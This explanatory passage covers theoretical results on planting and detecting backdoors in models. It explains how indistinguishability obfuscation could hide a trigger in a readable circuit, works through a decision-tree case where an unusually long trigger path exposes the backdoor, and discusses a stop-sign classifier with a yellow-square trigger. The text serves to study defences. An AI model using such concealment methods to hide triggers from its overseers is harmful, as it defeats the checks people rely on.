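Defence can fail when the defender has only realistic computing power. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a cryptographic method of rewriting programs. If two programs are the same size and behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. An attacker could use this method to hide the special treatment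 of the trigger in a circuit that the defender can read in full.

Between these cases are classes where defence is easier than learning. The paper's example is decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and give an answer at the end of each path. Suppose a tree has 1,000 endpoints, its inputs are strings of random bits, and each test checks one new bit. An endpoint after $k$ tests then receives $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. Endpoints after 17 or more tests together receive less than 1% of inputs, so an ordinary input almost always reaches an endpoint within 16 tests.

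Suppose the trigger reaches an answer after at most 16 questions in the original tree and after $k$ in the altered one. The two trees then give different answers on every input that follows both paths, which is at least $2^{-(16+k)}$ of all inputs. If the attacker may change the answer on at most $2^{-40}$ of inputs, $k$ must be at least 24. The defender can count the questions on the path and raise an alarm if there are 17 or more, without training anything or comparing the tree with a clean one.

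A convolutional classifier fits this theory only loosely. The trigger in the game is an ordinary input drawn at random, but ordinary traffic photographs almost never show a stop sign with the attacker's yellow square. The guarantee for the replacement network therefore doesn't cover such a picture, although the replacement might well classify it correctly. Training a replacement also requires ordinary images, which a buyer with only a file of weights doesn't have. And no theorem here establishes whether ordinary training produces networks closer to decision trees, where reading the structure is enough, or to obfuscated circuits.
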